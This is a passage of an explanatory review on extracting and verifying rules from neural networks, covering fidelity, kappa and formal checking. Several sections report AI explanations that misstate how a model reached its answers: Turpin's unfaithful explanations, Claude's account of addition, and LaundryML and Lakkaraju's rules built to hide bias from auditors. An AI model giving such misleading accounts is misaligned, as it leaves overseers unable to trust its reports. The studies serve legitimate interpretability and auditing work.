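The method found short programs that matched the transformers that could handle longer strings than those in their training data, but it found none for the transformers that could not. This fits the theory that transformers generalize to longer inputs when they have learned a simple program, though the others may follow programs that the method cannot express. The experiments used small models trained on artificial tasks, and a program with a 90 percent match still differs from the transformer on one input in ten.

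### Rules that a language model states in words

An easier way to get a rule from a large language model is to ask it how it reached its answer. The reply is readable, and getting it requires no access to the weights. But the model generates the reply in the same way as any other text, so it may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

One way to test a language model's explanation of its answer is to influence the answer and see whether the explanation mentions the influence. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and accuracy on some tasks fell sharply. The models' explanations gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern. Rules based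 on these explanations would mispredict the models' answers to the same questions with the options in a different order.

Researchers at Anthropic found a different kind of mismatch in 2025, when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, and add the tens.

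The carrying method that Claude states is correct and also gives 95. As a set of rules for predicting Claude's answers to such sums, it could have a fidelity of 100 percent, but it doesn't describe the steps Claude uses to reach them. The recurrent network that Michaud and colleagues studied did store a carry, so the same rule can accurately describe how one network computes its answers but not how another does.

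### A language model paired with a reasoner

A language model can also write rules for a separate program to apply. *Concept-RuleNet* (2025) does this for images. One model looks for visual concepts in the training images, and a language model combines these into rules. For a new image, a third model scores how well each of a rule's conditions holds, and the system combines the scores to decide whether the conclusion follows.

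Other systems rely more on a conventional solver. *Think-Verify-Revise* (2026) describes one, ILP-CoT, in which a language model that can process images proposes outlines of possible rules. A solver then looks for rules that fit the facts, searching only among those that match the outlines.

When a symbolic program applies the rules, it can print a proof that accurately shows how the answer followed from the rules and facts. In this respect the system is as transparent as MYCIN. However, the facts usually come from a neural network, and they can be false even when the proof is valid. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a red light, the proof that the car must stop will contain the same mistake.

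The proof also starts from the finished rules, so it does not explain why the language model wrote those rules and not others. MYCIN's developers could ask physicians about the rules they had supplied, and test those rules on cases. People can also test a language model's rules on cases, but if they ask the model why it included a condition, they get another explanation in words, which may be as inaccurate as Claude's account of addition.

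## Measuring agreement between rules and network

The rule a language model outputs to explain how it adds can match all its answers and still misdescribe its steps. Most extracted rule sets agree with the network less closely, and researchers usually report the agreement as a single percentage. That percentage can be high for reasons that have little to do with how well the rules describe the network.

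### Four criteria

The 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle also gave four criteria for judging extracted rules, which Zhou defines as follows. Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the rules match the network's answer, and accuracy is the share on which they match the correct answer. Consistency means that retraining the network and extracting new rules gives the same classifications of the test cases. Comprehensibility is measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

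Consistency depends on training as well as extraction. Units P and Q, for example, both classify all eight patients correctly but disagree on eight of the 54 possible combinations. If two training runs produced P and Q, rules that described each perfectly would agree on only 46 of the 54, or 85 percent.

Shorter rules usually have lower fidelity. *ReasonX* (2026) approximates an ensemble of decision trees with a single tree at most three tests deep, which has a fidelity of 92.1 percent on new cases. A deeper tree would agree with the ensemble more often but give more complicated rules. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to judge without knowing the size of the rule set.

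### Zhou's dilemma

Suppose a network is right on 90 of 100 cases and the rules are right on 95. The rules must then be right on at least five cases that the network gets wrong, so their fidelity is at most 95 percent. It could be lower. If the network's ten errors and the rules' five errors all fall on different cases, the two disagree 15 times and the fidelity is 85 percent. In general, fidelity lies between these limits:

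1 − (network's error rate + rules' error rate) ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − (difference between the two error rates)

Zhou calls this conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. When the network gets a case wrong, a rule can either reproduce the mistake, which lowers the rules' accuracy, or correct it, which lowers their fidelity. Zhou had encountered this problem with an earlier extraction program. One setting produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, another produced the reverse, and the four criteria gave no basis for choosing between them.

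Zhou proposes deciding first what the rules are for. If they will replace the network, fidelity should not count, because there is no reason to copy the network's mistakes. If they are meant to explain the network, accuracy should not count, and rules more accurate than the network are undesirable because they don't show how it works. By this standard, Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules, which corrected most of the network's errors, were a good replacement for the network but a poor guide to its mistakes.

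### Accuracy in place of fidelity

Some papers do not distinguish fidelity from accuracy. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) observes that "fidelity" in the literature often refers to agreement with the training data instead of with the network. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) reports that its rules were more accurate than those of competing methods and treats this as demonstrating high fidelity. The rules were right at most 94 percent of the time and the networks more than 95 percent, so by the limits above, fidelity could be as low as about 89 percent.

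*From MLPs to Logic* (Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, LogicNN workshop, 2026) describes extracting rules for diagnosing breast cancer from a neural network. The researchers trained the network on a standard set of 569 cases, and it was 94 percent accurate. They then fitted a decision tree to the network's answers and turned the tree into 14 rules, which were 89 percent accurate. After selection, four rules reached 92 percent.

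The 92 percent measures agreement with the patients' diagnoses. Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity and list it as a measure, but don't report it. Given error rates of 6 and 8 percent, fidelity could be anywhere from 86 to 98 percent. They also applied the method to diabetes, where the network was 77 percent accurate and eight selected rules were 73 percent accurate, so fidelity could be anywhere from 50 to 96 percent.

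The way the rules were selected makes the missing figure more important. One procedure deleted rules whose removal raised accuracy, which reduced the 14 rules to 11 and brought accuracy to 92 percent. But a rule that lowers accuracy may accurately describe a mistake the network makes. Another procedure chose the final four rules by how much each contributed to the rule set's predictions. Neither procedure compares the remaining rules with the network.

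Alsowail and colleagues then built a new network from the selected rules. They point out that this network cannot make a prediction outside those rules. That guarantee applies to the new network, and they acknowledge that the decision tree only approximates the original network.

### High fidelity from a useless rule

If a network outputs "no" in 95 percent of cases, the rule "always no" has a fidelity of 95 percent. But the rule doesn't explain when the network outputs "yes", which is probably what the user wants to know.

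Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The value of pₑ is the sum, over all answers, of the share of cases in which the network gives that answer times the share in which the rules give it. For "always no", pₑ is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. This equals the observed agreement, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1.

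Now suppose that in 1,000 cases the network answers "yes" 50 times. Another rule set also answers "yes" 50 times, but only 25 of these are the same cases. It disagrees with the network on 50 cases in total, so it has the same fidelity as "always no". The other scores separate the two:

| Score | Always no | Other rule set |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 95% | 95% |
| Share of the network's "yes" answers reproduced | 0% | 50% |
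| Share of the network's "no" answers reproduced | 100% | 97.4% |
| Average of these two shares | 50% | 73.7% |
| κ | 0 | 0.47 |

*Comparison of symbolic regression algorithms in Star/galaxy/quasar separation* (2026) uses κ and the average over classes to compare formulas with the true labels of objects in the sky. The same calculations measure fidelity if the network's outputs replace the true labels.

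Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a ranking. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automatic classifiers that judged whether language models' explanations were faithful. On one type of test, the classifiers agreed in 80.8 percent of cases, with a κ of 0.42. On another, they agreed in 82.3 percent of cases, but κ was lower, at 0.35.

Because κ is a single number, it can hide poor agreement on a rare class when there are several classes. Scores for each class reveal this.

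Some researchers now require several measures at once. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for simple rules to describe transformers that classify table rows from labeled examples. They call a rule faithful only if κ is at least 0.8, the rule's accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's, its predicted probabilities correlate with the model's at 0.85 or more, and it passes a test that changes the model's internals. For one model, TabPFNv2, they proposed a weighted vote over the labels of the example rows, which passed on 40 of 49 data sets. A similar rule for another model, Mitra, failed because its accuracy was 4.5 points below the model's.

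### Cases unlike the sample

All these scores depend on which cases are in the sample, just as the choice of queries mattered for Trepan. Rules that match a network on familiar cases may disagree with it on unfamiliar ones, where users have the least experience to rely on.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured this effect. They trained small transformers to predict the next closing bracket in strings with 20 kinds of brackets, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the numbers that determine where a model attends, either by keeping only a few dimensions or by replacing each list of numbers with the nearest of a few typical ones. The second method uses the same kind of grouping as early methods for extracting automata from recurrent networks.

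With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of brackets. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often gave different answers, so someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated the original.

Another simplification directed all of the model's attention to the single highest-scoring token. It matched the original on every test except strings nested more deeply than those in training, where the original was right about 75 percent of the time and the simplified model did slightly better.

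Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the code. On those words, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original model to 75 percent on Java and to as low as 61 percent on other programming languages. But they found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, so not every change in the data produces one.

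One probable cause is that simplification keeps the features that vary most, even if others are just as important. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this in a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. With only two components of its internal values, the network identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

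Rules that disagree with a network can be more accurate than the network. On three clinical data sets, the rules that *NeuroRule* evolved from networks were usually slightly less accurate than the networks on familiar data but more accurate on unfamiliar data. By Zhou's distinction, this makes the rules better as replacements for the networks, but any gain in accuracy must come from cases where the rules and the network disagree.

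### High fidelity without the network's advantage

A network's advantage over a simple method may come from a small share of its answers. Suppose the network is right on 90 of 100 cases and the simple method on 85. Extracted rules with 95 percent fidelity could disagree with the network on exactly the five cases that account for its lead.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, reports an example with linear formulas instead of rules. Scores are R², where 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. A network that predicted medical insurance costs scored 0.87, and a linear formula fitted directly to the data scored 0.78. A second linear formula, fitted to the network's predictions, matched them closely, with a score of 0.92, but scored only 0.67 on the actual costs, lower than the formula fitted directly to the data.

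The drop below 0.78 is surprising, even though a linear formula can be expected to miss the nonlinear part of what a network has learned. If all three models had been fitted and scored on the same data, the drop would mean that about 85 percent of the network's squared error was a linear function of the inputs, which training should have removed. Details of the training or the data split therefore probably enlarged the gap.

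Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only data from the middle 80 percent of incomes, and fitted a linear formula to the network. In this range, the formula predicted prices much less accurately than the network did, but in the top 10 percent of incomes it predicted them more accurately, because the network's own errors had grown. The formula's fidelity score, which measures how closely it matched the network, was about 0.65 in both ranges despite this reversal.

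### Rules that match and mislead

Even when rules reproduce nearly all of a model's answers, they may mention different features from the ones the model uses. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether such rules can mislead people who know the field. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a program should use to decide on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the program to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

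Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite: it used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. The model was itself a set of rules, so people could also judge it directly. They made three further rule sets to explain it, controlling which of the four features each one mentioned. They showed 41 of the students either the model or one of the explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

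| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The three explanations had almost the same fidelity, yet trust ranged from 10 to 88 percent. Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the differences are very large. Lakkaraju and Bastani had told the students beforehand that the explanations showed only correlations.

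This works because other features can stand in for race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even perfect fidelity on the data doesn't prevent this kind of deception. Suppose two features always have the same value. The model outputs "yes" when the second is at least zero, and the explanation predicts "yes" when the first is. The two agree on every case that occurs, although they use different features. They would disagree on an invented case in which one feature is positive and the other negative, so a guarantee of agreement on all possible inputs would rule out the deception.

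Invented cases can also reveal that an explanation omits a feature the model uses. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, point out that if two inputs differ in only one feature and the model gives different decisions, that feature must matter, even if the explanation omits it. For example, an auditor could submit the same defendant twice and change only the race. If the decision stays the same, race may still matter for other defendants.

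Lakkaraju and Bastani tried something similar with the six remaining students, who could ask for explanations showing how the model treated defendants of different races or genders. Only one of them trusted the model.

### Making an unfair model look fair

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, considered a company that wants to hide its model's unfairness from an auditor. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive a favorable prediction. Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of rules that minimize

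(1 − β) × (disagreement with the model) + β × (unfairness of the rules) + λ × (number of rules)

A higher β gives more weight to how fair the rule list looks, and a higher λ gives more weight to how short it is. For each data set, they produced 50 rule lists with each of 12 combinations of settings. From the lists that were at most half as unfair as the model, they chose the one with the highest fidelity.

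The models were random forests, which combine many decision trees. One predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other predicted whether people with a criminal record in Florida would offend again:

| Data | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.13 (gender) | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | 0.17 (race) | 0.080 | 74.8% |

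An automatic auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the income model but the least important in the rules. For predicting reoffending, race ranked fifth in the model and thirteenth in the rules. Aïvodji and colleagues also produced separate explanations for individual women whom the income model had rejected. With the highest β, they found a rule list for each woman that gave the same decision as the model and had zero unfairness among similar people.

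The two experiments misuse fidelity in different ways. Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanations can mislead even if they reproduce every decision the model makes. LaundryML's rules must disagree with the model on some decisions, because rules that made all the same decisions for the same people would be exactly as unfair. An auditor who can see the model's decisions could calculate its unfairness directly, so the deception depends on the auditor accepting the rules as a substitute for the model.

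### Rudin's argument and the reply

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that approximate explanations of black box models should not be used in areas like medicine and criminal justice. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because an explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model, and no one would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and a user who doesn't know which cases those are cannot trust the explanation.

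Rudin's more important objection is that explanations may use different features from the model. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear formula to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will be arrested again. The formula included race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Correlated features could make COMPAS look more biased than it is, whereas in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment they made a biased model look acceptable. Rudin would call such formulas "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

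Rudin proposes instead to start with a model that people can read. CORELS, the program that Aïvodji and colleagues modified for LaundryML, produced three rules about age and past crimes. These rules predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person.

"Must be wrong" is too strong as a general claim. The rule "2 of {a, b, c}" gives exactly the same answers as networks A and B, and max-Neural-LP has exact rules for every graph. Rudin could respond that in those cases people should use the rules and drop the network. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for networks that have no short exact description.

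If extracted rules match a network's answers on 90 percent of cases, a user can check whether a particular case is among the other 10 percent by running both the rules and the network on it. But a matching answer does not show that the network reached it for the reason given in the rule, because the network may have relied on different features.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, but argue that they can still be useful. Scientists also learn from idealized models that are literally false. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. In another, radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions rose by 4.7 percentage points when the system highlighted the parts of an X-ray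 that had influenced it. They also acknowledge studies in which explanations made joint decisions worse, or in which people trusted empty explanations as much as real ones. Researchers therefore have to test whether an approximation helps in each use.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds the condition that users must know where and how the explanation departs from the model. For extracted rules, this would mean reporting the kind of cases tested, the fidelity for each class, and the cases on which the rules fail. Users still could not tell from such a report whether the rules had replaced a feature the network uses with a correlated one, unless the tests included cases where one feature occurs without the other.

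Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, show that a checked approximation can be useful. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and planted one flaw, such as reversing the effect of age, in each of 24 copies of them. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, using only the model's predictions. It wrote formulas that fitted the models with an average R² of 0.976 and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, while a program written for these kinds of flaws found all 24 flaws.

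The formulas were faithful but hard to read, typically with 128 terms. GPT-6 Astra reported many other problems. Because the audit used queries, Liu and Yang could check these reports with more queries. Of the 1,089 reports they could check, 60 percent failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, but 15 percent of all the checked reports described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model.

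A rule that matches the model may still be wrong about patients, because the model itself may be wrong. GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships from the eight unaltered models, and only 11 percent of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 percent for pairs of features chosen at random.

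## Rules proved to hold for every input

Liu and Yang could test a report about a model only on the patients they queried. A program that has the network's weights can try to prove that a rule has no exceptions. It searches for a counterexample, which is an input that meets the rule's conditions but does not lead the network to the rule's conclusion. A single counterexample refutes the rule, and a proof that none exists shows that the rule is sound. MACIE's bound is enough for one threshold unit, but hidden layers make the search harder.

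### Passing intervals through a network

*Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1995) introduced validity interval analysis. The method gives every unit an interval in which its output must lie. The rule's conditions set the intervals for the inputs, and the opposite of the rule's conclusion sets the interval for the output unit. The method narrows these intervals step by step. If any interval becomes empty, the rule has no counterexample.

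Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, between 0 and 1, and two logistic units:

net input of hidden unit h = 4a + 2b − 3

net input of output unit = 5h − 2

The network answers "yes" when the output unit's net input is above zero. To prove the rule IF a ≥ 0.8 THEN yes, the program works from both ends:

- **Forward:** a is at least 0.8 and b is at least 0, so h has a net input of at least 0.2 and an output of at least 0.55.
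- **Backward:** A "no" requires 5h − 2 to be zero or less, so h must be at most 0.4.

No value of h satisfies both, so the rule holds for all the infinitely many inputs it covers. The backward phase can continue to the inputs. For h to be at most 0.4, 4a + 2b must be at most 2.59, so a is at most 0.65. The program can therefore relax the rule's condition to a > 0.65.

For larger networks, Thrun found each bound with linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. To extract rules, his program starts from a single case and widens the intervals around it as long as the proof succeeds.

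Thrun applied the method to a network that predicts the position of a robot's hand from the angles of its joints. The rules had to separate safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. One rule had only two conditions, that the second joint's angle is at most 90.5° and the third's is at most 27.3°, and it covered 17.1 percent of all configurations.

Covering the rest took far more rules. In the paper's table, the first 10 rules covered 30.2 percent of the configurations, the first 100 covered 47.8 percent, and the first 10,000 covered 84.4 percent. (In the text, 11 rules cover more than half, which does not match the table.) Every rule is sound, but the set is already much too long to read. No finite number of these rules can cover every configuration, because each rule covers a box and the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved.

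The analysis can also fail to prove a true rule, because it treats each layer of weights separately. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two hidden units output x, and two others output 1 − x. The four outputs always add up to 2, so an output unit that fires when their sum exceeds 1.5 always fires. But the intervals only limit each hidden unit to values between 0 and 1. Any one unit could take any value in that range and the sum could still be below 1.5 if the other three were low enough, so the program cannot narrow any interval and fails to prove the rule.

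### Solvers that split the problem

Splitting the range of x into five equal parts solves this problem. If x is between 0 and 0.2, for example, the units that compute 1 − x each output at least 0.8, so the sum is at least 1.6. The same bound holds in each of the other four parts, so the five proofs together cover every value of x.

Modern verifiers, programs that prove properties of networks, combine bounds and splitting in a method called branch and bound. They mostly deal with ReLU units, which output their net input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes a verifier that splits on the units instead of the inputs. When its bounds are too loose, it picks a ReLU unit and considers separately the case where the unit's net input is positive and the case where it is not. The unit is linear in each case,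 so the bounds become tighter. The verifier also searches directly for counterexamples.

Once the verifier has fixed the state of every ReLU, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can check whether the rule holds for the inputs that produce those states. But 50 units have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of states, or about a quadrillion. With good bounds, the verifier can rule out most of them without examining each one. Even so, verifiers usually have a time limit, so they may return a proof, a counterexample, or no answer.

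### How hard checking can be

In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Adrian Wurm proved that checking whether a rule holds for every input is co-NP-complete for both ReLU networks and Boolean networks, which have threshold units and weights of −1, 0 or 1. The problem is in co-NP because, when a rule fails, there is a short counterexample that can be checked quickly. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would yield fast methods for all problems in co-NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

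The proof for ReLU networks uses 3SAT, a well-known hard problem. An example is:

(a OR b OR c) AND (NOT a OR NOT b OR c)

The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause (the part in each pair of brackets) true. Wurm turns such a formula into a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable:

1. Each variable gets two hidden units. For a, these output 2a − 1 and 1 − 2a, with negative values replaced by 0. If a is 1, they output 1 and 0, and if a is 0, they output 0 and 1. They stand for "a" and "NOT a".
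2. Each clause gets a unit that adds its three values and replaces any sum above 1 by 1.
3. The output unit adds up the clauses and subtracts one less than the number of clauses. It outputs 0 if the result is negative.

With two clauses, the output is their sum minus 1, which reaches 1 only if both clauses equal 1. The rule to check is IF every input is between 0 and 1 THEN the output is below 1. This rule is false because c = 1 satisfies both clauses. It would be true if no choice of values satisfied the formula. Inputs such as 0.7 cannot make the rule false when the formula has no solution, because if they bring the output to 1, rounding them gives values that satisfy the formula. A fast method for checking rules would therefore also solve 3SAT.

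For Boolean networks, Wurm puts the formula into the rule's conditions and gives the rule a conclusion that can never be true, so the rule holds only if no input can satisfy its conditions. Such a rule would be hard to read, but short rules can be just as hard to check, because a Boolean network can compute the formula instead.

These results rule out a method that is fast for every network and every rule, unless co-NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, but a particular check may still be fast. If all the weights in a feedforward network are positive, for example, a rule that requires certain inputs to be on can be checked by running the network once with all other inputs off. Even in a large network, a lucky guess can quickly refute a false rule by finding an input that breaks it.

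### Consistent and exhaustive rule sets

Wurm also asks whether a set of rules is consistent, meaning that some network could obey all of them, and exhaustive, meaning that the set never allows more than one output for the same input. Suppose a network has one input, x, and a numerical output. The rule IF x ≤ 0 THEN output = 0 is consistent but not exhaustive, because it allows any output for positive x. Adding IF x ≥ 0 THEN output = 0 makes the set exhaustive. If the rule added to the first is instead IF −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 THEN output = 1, the set is inconsistent, because the two rules require different outputs when x is between −1 and 0.

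Deciding whether a set of ordinary IF-THEN rules about a ReLU network is consistent is co-NP-hard, and so is deciding whether it is exhaustive. Neither property depends on the network the rules came from, so a consistent and exhaustive set could perfectly describe a different network. The two properties therefore cannot replace soundness and completeness.

Wurm proved that if a finite set of such rules is consistent and exhaustive, the only ReLU network that satisfies it has the same output for every input. This is because each rule gives a range of allowed outputs for a region of inputs. For example, the rule "IF 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 THEN the output is between 0 and 1" allows the output to equal x, but it also allows many other functions. More rules can narrow the range, but a finite number cannot exactly specify an output that changes with the input. This limit applies to numerical outputs, but rules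 can determine a network's yes-or-no answer for every input, as the three rules for network A do.

### Auditing the rules of Anchors

Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, explains a single prediction with a short rule. It uses a sample to estimate the rule's precision, which is the share of inputs meeting the rule's conditions for which the model gives the same answer. A solver can check how far that estimate holds beyond the sample.

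Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, checked whether rules hold for every input to boosted trees, which add up scores from many small decision trees. Boosted trees are not neural networks, but the check is the same. The program translates the model into logical formulas and uses a solver to search for a counterexample.

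In one example, a model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors gave the rule IF NOT hair AND NOT milk AND NOT toothed AND NOT fins THEN reptile. But the data also contained a toad that met all four conditions, and the model classified it as an amphibian. The repaired rule has six conditions instead of four, but no exceptions: IF NOT feathers AND NOT milk AND backbone AND NOT fins AND no legs AND tail THEN reptile.

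Ignatiev and colleagues checked a rule for every distinct case in five data sets:

| Prediction | Anchors rules with a counterexample | Average conditions, Anchors | Average conditions, proved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Bad loans | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending (North Carolina) | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Credit risk | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

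The proved rules are longer but mostly still readable. Repairs took an average of about 8 seconds each for credit risk and less than half a second for the other data sets.

A rule that Anchors estimates to have a precision of 0.95 may have exceptions, so a counterexample does not contradict the estimate. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, therefore measured how many exceptions there were. They used binarized neural networks, whose weights and unit outputs are all −1 or 1, so that a logical formula could represent the whole network. A program then estimated how many inputs satisfy a rule's conditions, and for how many of these the network gives the answer the rule predicts.

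Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99 on all three data sets. The average gap between this estimate and the counted precision was 0.13 for loans, 0.25 for reoffending and 0.34 for income, so the income rules held for only about two thirds of the inputs they covered. When Narodytska and colleagues counted only inputs that differed from the original case in at most half of the remaining features, the gaps fell to 0.08 for loans, 0.21 for reoffending and 0.20 for income.

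Some of the gap probably arises because Anchors samples cases that resemble the training data, while the count gives equal weight to every combination of features, including ones that never occur. The choice of cases also affected Trepan's results.

### Conditions that guarantee the answer

Ignatiev and colleagues obtained their proved rules with a program that starts with all the features of a case, which trivially guarantee the answer, and tries to remove them one at a time. It leaves a feature out only if the solver proves that the answer stays the same whatever that feature's value. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the same approach for neural networks, with a verifier as the solver. MACIE's justifications were an early form of such sufficient conditions.

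The result has no unnecessary conditions, but it may not be the shortest possible rule. Suppose the model computes "a OR (b AND c)" and all three are true. If the program removes a first, it ends with IF b AND c, but if it removes b and c first, it ends with the shorter IF a. Finding the shortest rule is harder still. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), it is Σ₂ᴾ-hard for general networks, and researchers believe such problems are harder than those in co-NP.

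Neural additive models are an easier special case. A separate small network processes each feature, and the model adds up the networks' outputs. The worst effect of each missing feature can therefore be calculated separately, so the shortest rule keeps the features with the largest possible effects, much as for a single threshold unit. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies guaranteed explanations for these models.

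For ordinary networks, deletion needs one verifier query per feature. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) notes that these queries concern the same network and differ only in which features are fixed. De Palma and colleagues therefore reuse parts of earlier proofs.

Their example is a small network that diagnoses breast cancer from nine features, each of which may change by up to 0.6. The verifier proves that features 1 to 5 and 8 can vary together without changing the answer. It finds a counterexample when feature 6 varies as well, and it runs out of time on features 7 and 9. Ordinary deletion then has to keep 6, 7 and 9, which gives a sound rule, but 7 and 9 may be unnecessary and kept only because the verifier was too slow.

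The effect is much larger in a network with about 230,000 ReLUs that recognizes handwritten digits. For one digit, the explanation covered a large part of the image, which De Palma and colleagues considered too much to be meaningful. Their method therefore separates pixels for which the verifier found a counterexample from pixels on which it timed out. The pixels with counterexamples were few, and they showed how the digit could turn into another one.

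The guarantee also holds only within a set distance of the original image. In this example, it covers every image in which each pixel changes by at most 0.25, but not every image that contains the same highlighted pixels.

### Translating the whole network

A program can translate a network into an equivalent form that is easier to analyze, instead of checking rules one by one. One such form is a decision diagram, a flowchart of yes/no tests in which different paths can merge. For "at least two of {a, b, c}", a diagram needs four tests, one fewer than a tree, because two paths can share the test of c. For "at least five of ten", it needs 30 tests, compared with 252 plain rules.

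Diagrams stay this small when the output depends only on how many inputs are on. If every input has a different weight, few paths may merge, and the diagram can grow exponentially. A small binarized network can always be translated into a diagram, if necessary by listing every combination of inputs. Narodytska and colleagues suggested using such diagrams to calculate precision exactly, and said the main challenge was building an effective translator.

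For ReLU networks, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, describe an exact translation into a decision tree called EC-DT. Each test asks whether a hidden unit's net input is positive. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, h = ReLU(2a − b), and answers "yes" when h + b − 1 is above zero. If 2a − b is positive, the sum is 2a − 1, and otherwise it is b − 1. The tree therefore gives two rules:

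- IF 2a > b AND a > 0.5 THEN yes.
- IF 2a ≤ b AND b > 1 THEN yes.

These rules match the network on every input. The tree needs a path for every combination of unit states that can occur, so it can grow very large as units are added. Ten hidden units in one layer with two inputs allow at most 56 combinations, but 20 units with 20 inputs allow up to 1,048,576. The conditions also become weighted sums of all the inputs, which are no easier to read than the weights. Nguyen and colleagues developed a second method, Extended C-Net, which learns part of the tree from data. It produced the most compact trees, but EC-DT preserved fidelity better.

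### Units that are logical connectives

Another way to get an exact formula is to train the network so that its units become logical operations. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, does this with Łukasiewicz logic, in which statements can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Its basic operations are:

- NOT x = 1 − x
- x AND y = x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative
- x OR y = x + y, or 1 if that is larger than 1

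A unit can compute these exactly if its weights are −1, 0 or 1, its bias is an integer, and its activation function only cuts the sum off at 0 and 1. Take a unit with weights of 1 for a, −1 for b and 1 for c. With on/off inputs, its meaning depends on the bias:

| Bias | What the unit computes |
|---|---|
| −1 | a AND NOT b AND c |
| 0 | at least 2 of {a, NOT b, c} |
| 1 | a OR NOT b OR c |

The first and last rows are also exact for graded inputs. If a is 0.9, b is 0.2 and c is 0.8, the AND unit outputs 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.5, which is the formula's value in Łukasiewicz logic.

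The middle row contains only integers, but it is not a single AND or OR. Leandro's method replaces such a unit with two smaller ones and keeps the closest match. One of the best candidates, "(a OR NOT b) AND c", is wrong in one of the eight on/off cases. The method therefore has no exact short formula for the kind of function that networks A and B compute, although an m-of-n rule expresses it easily.

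Ordinary training produces weights such as 0.73, so the program has to move them to integers, which Leandro calls crystallization. The paper compares three ways of doing this:

- **Levenberg–Marquardt training** uses estimates of the error's curvature to take large steps, and near the end a smooth function pulls each weight toward the nearest integer. It sometimes fails to reach integers.
- **Straight-through estimation** computes the network's answers with rounded weights but applies the corrections to an unrounded copy. It always ends with integers.
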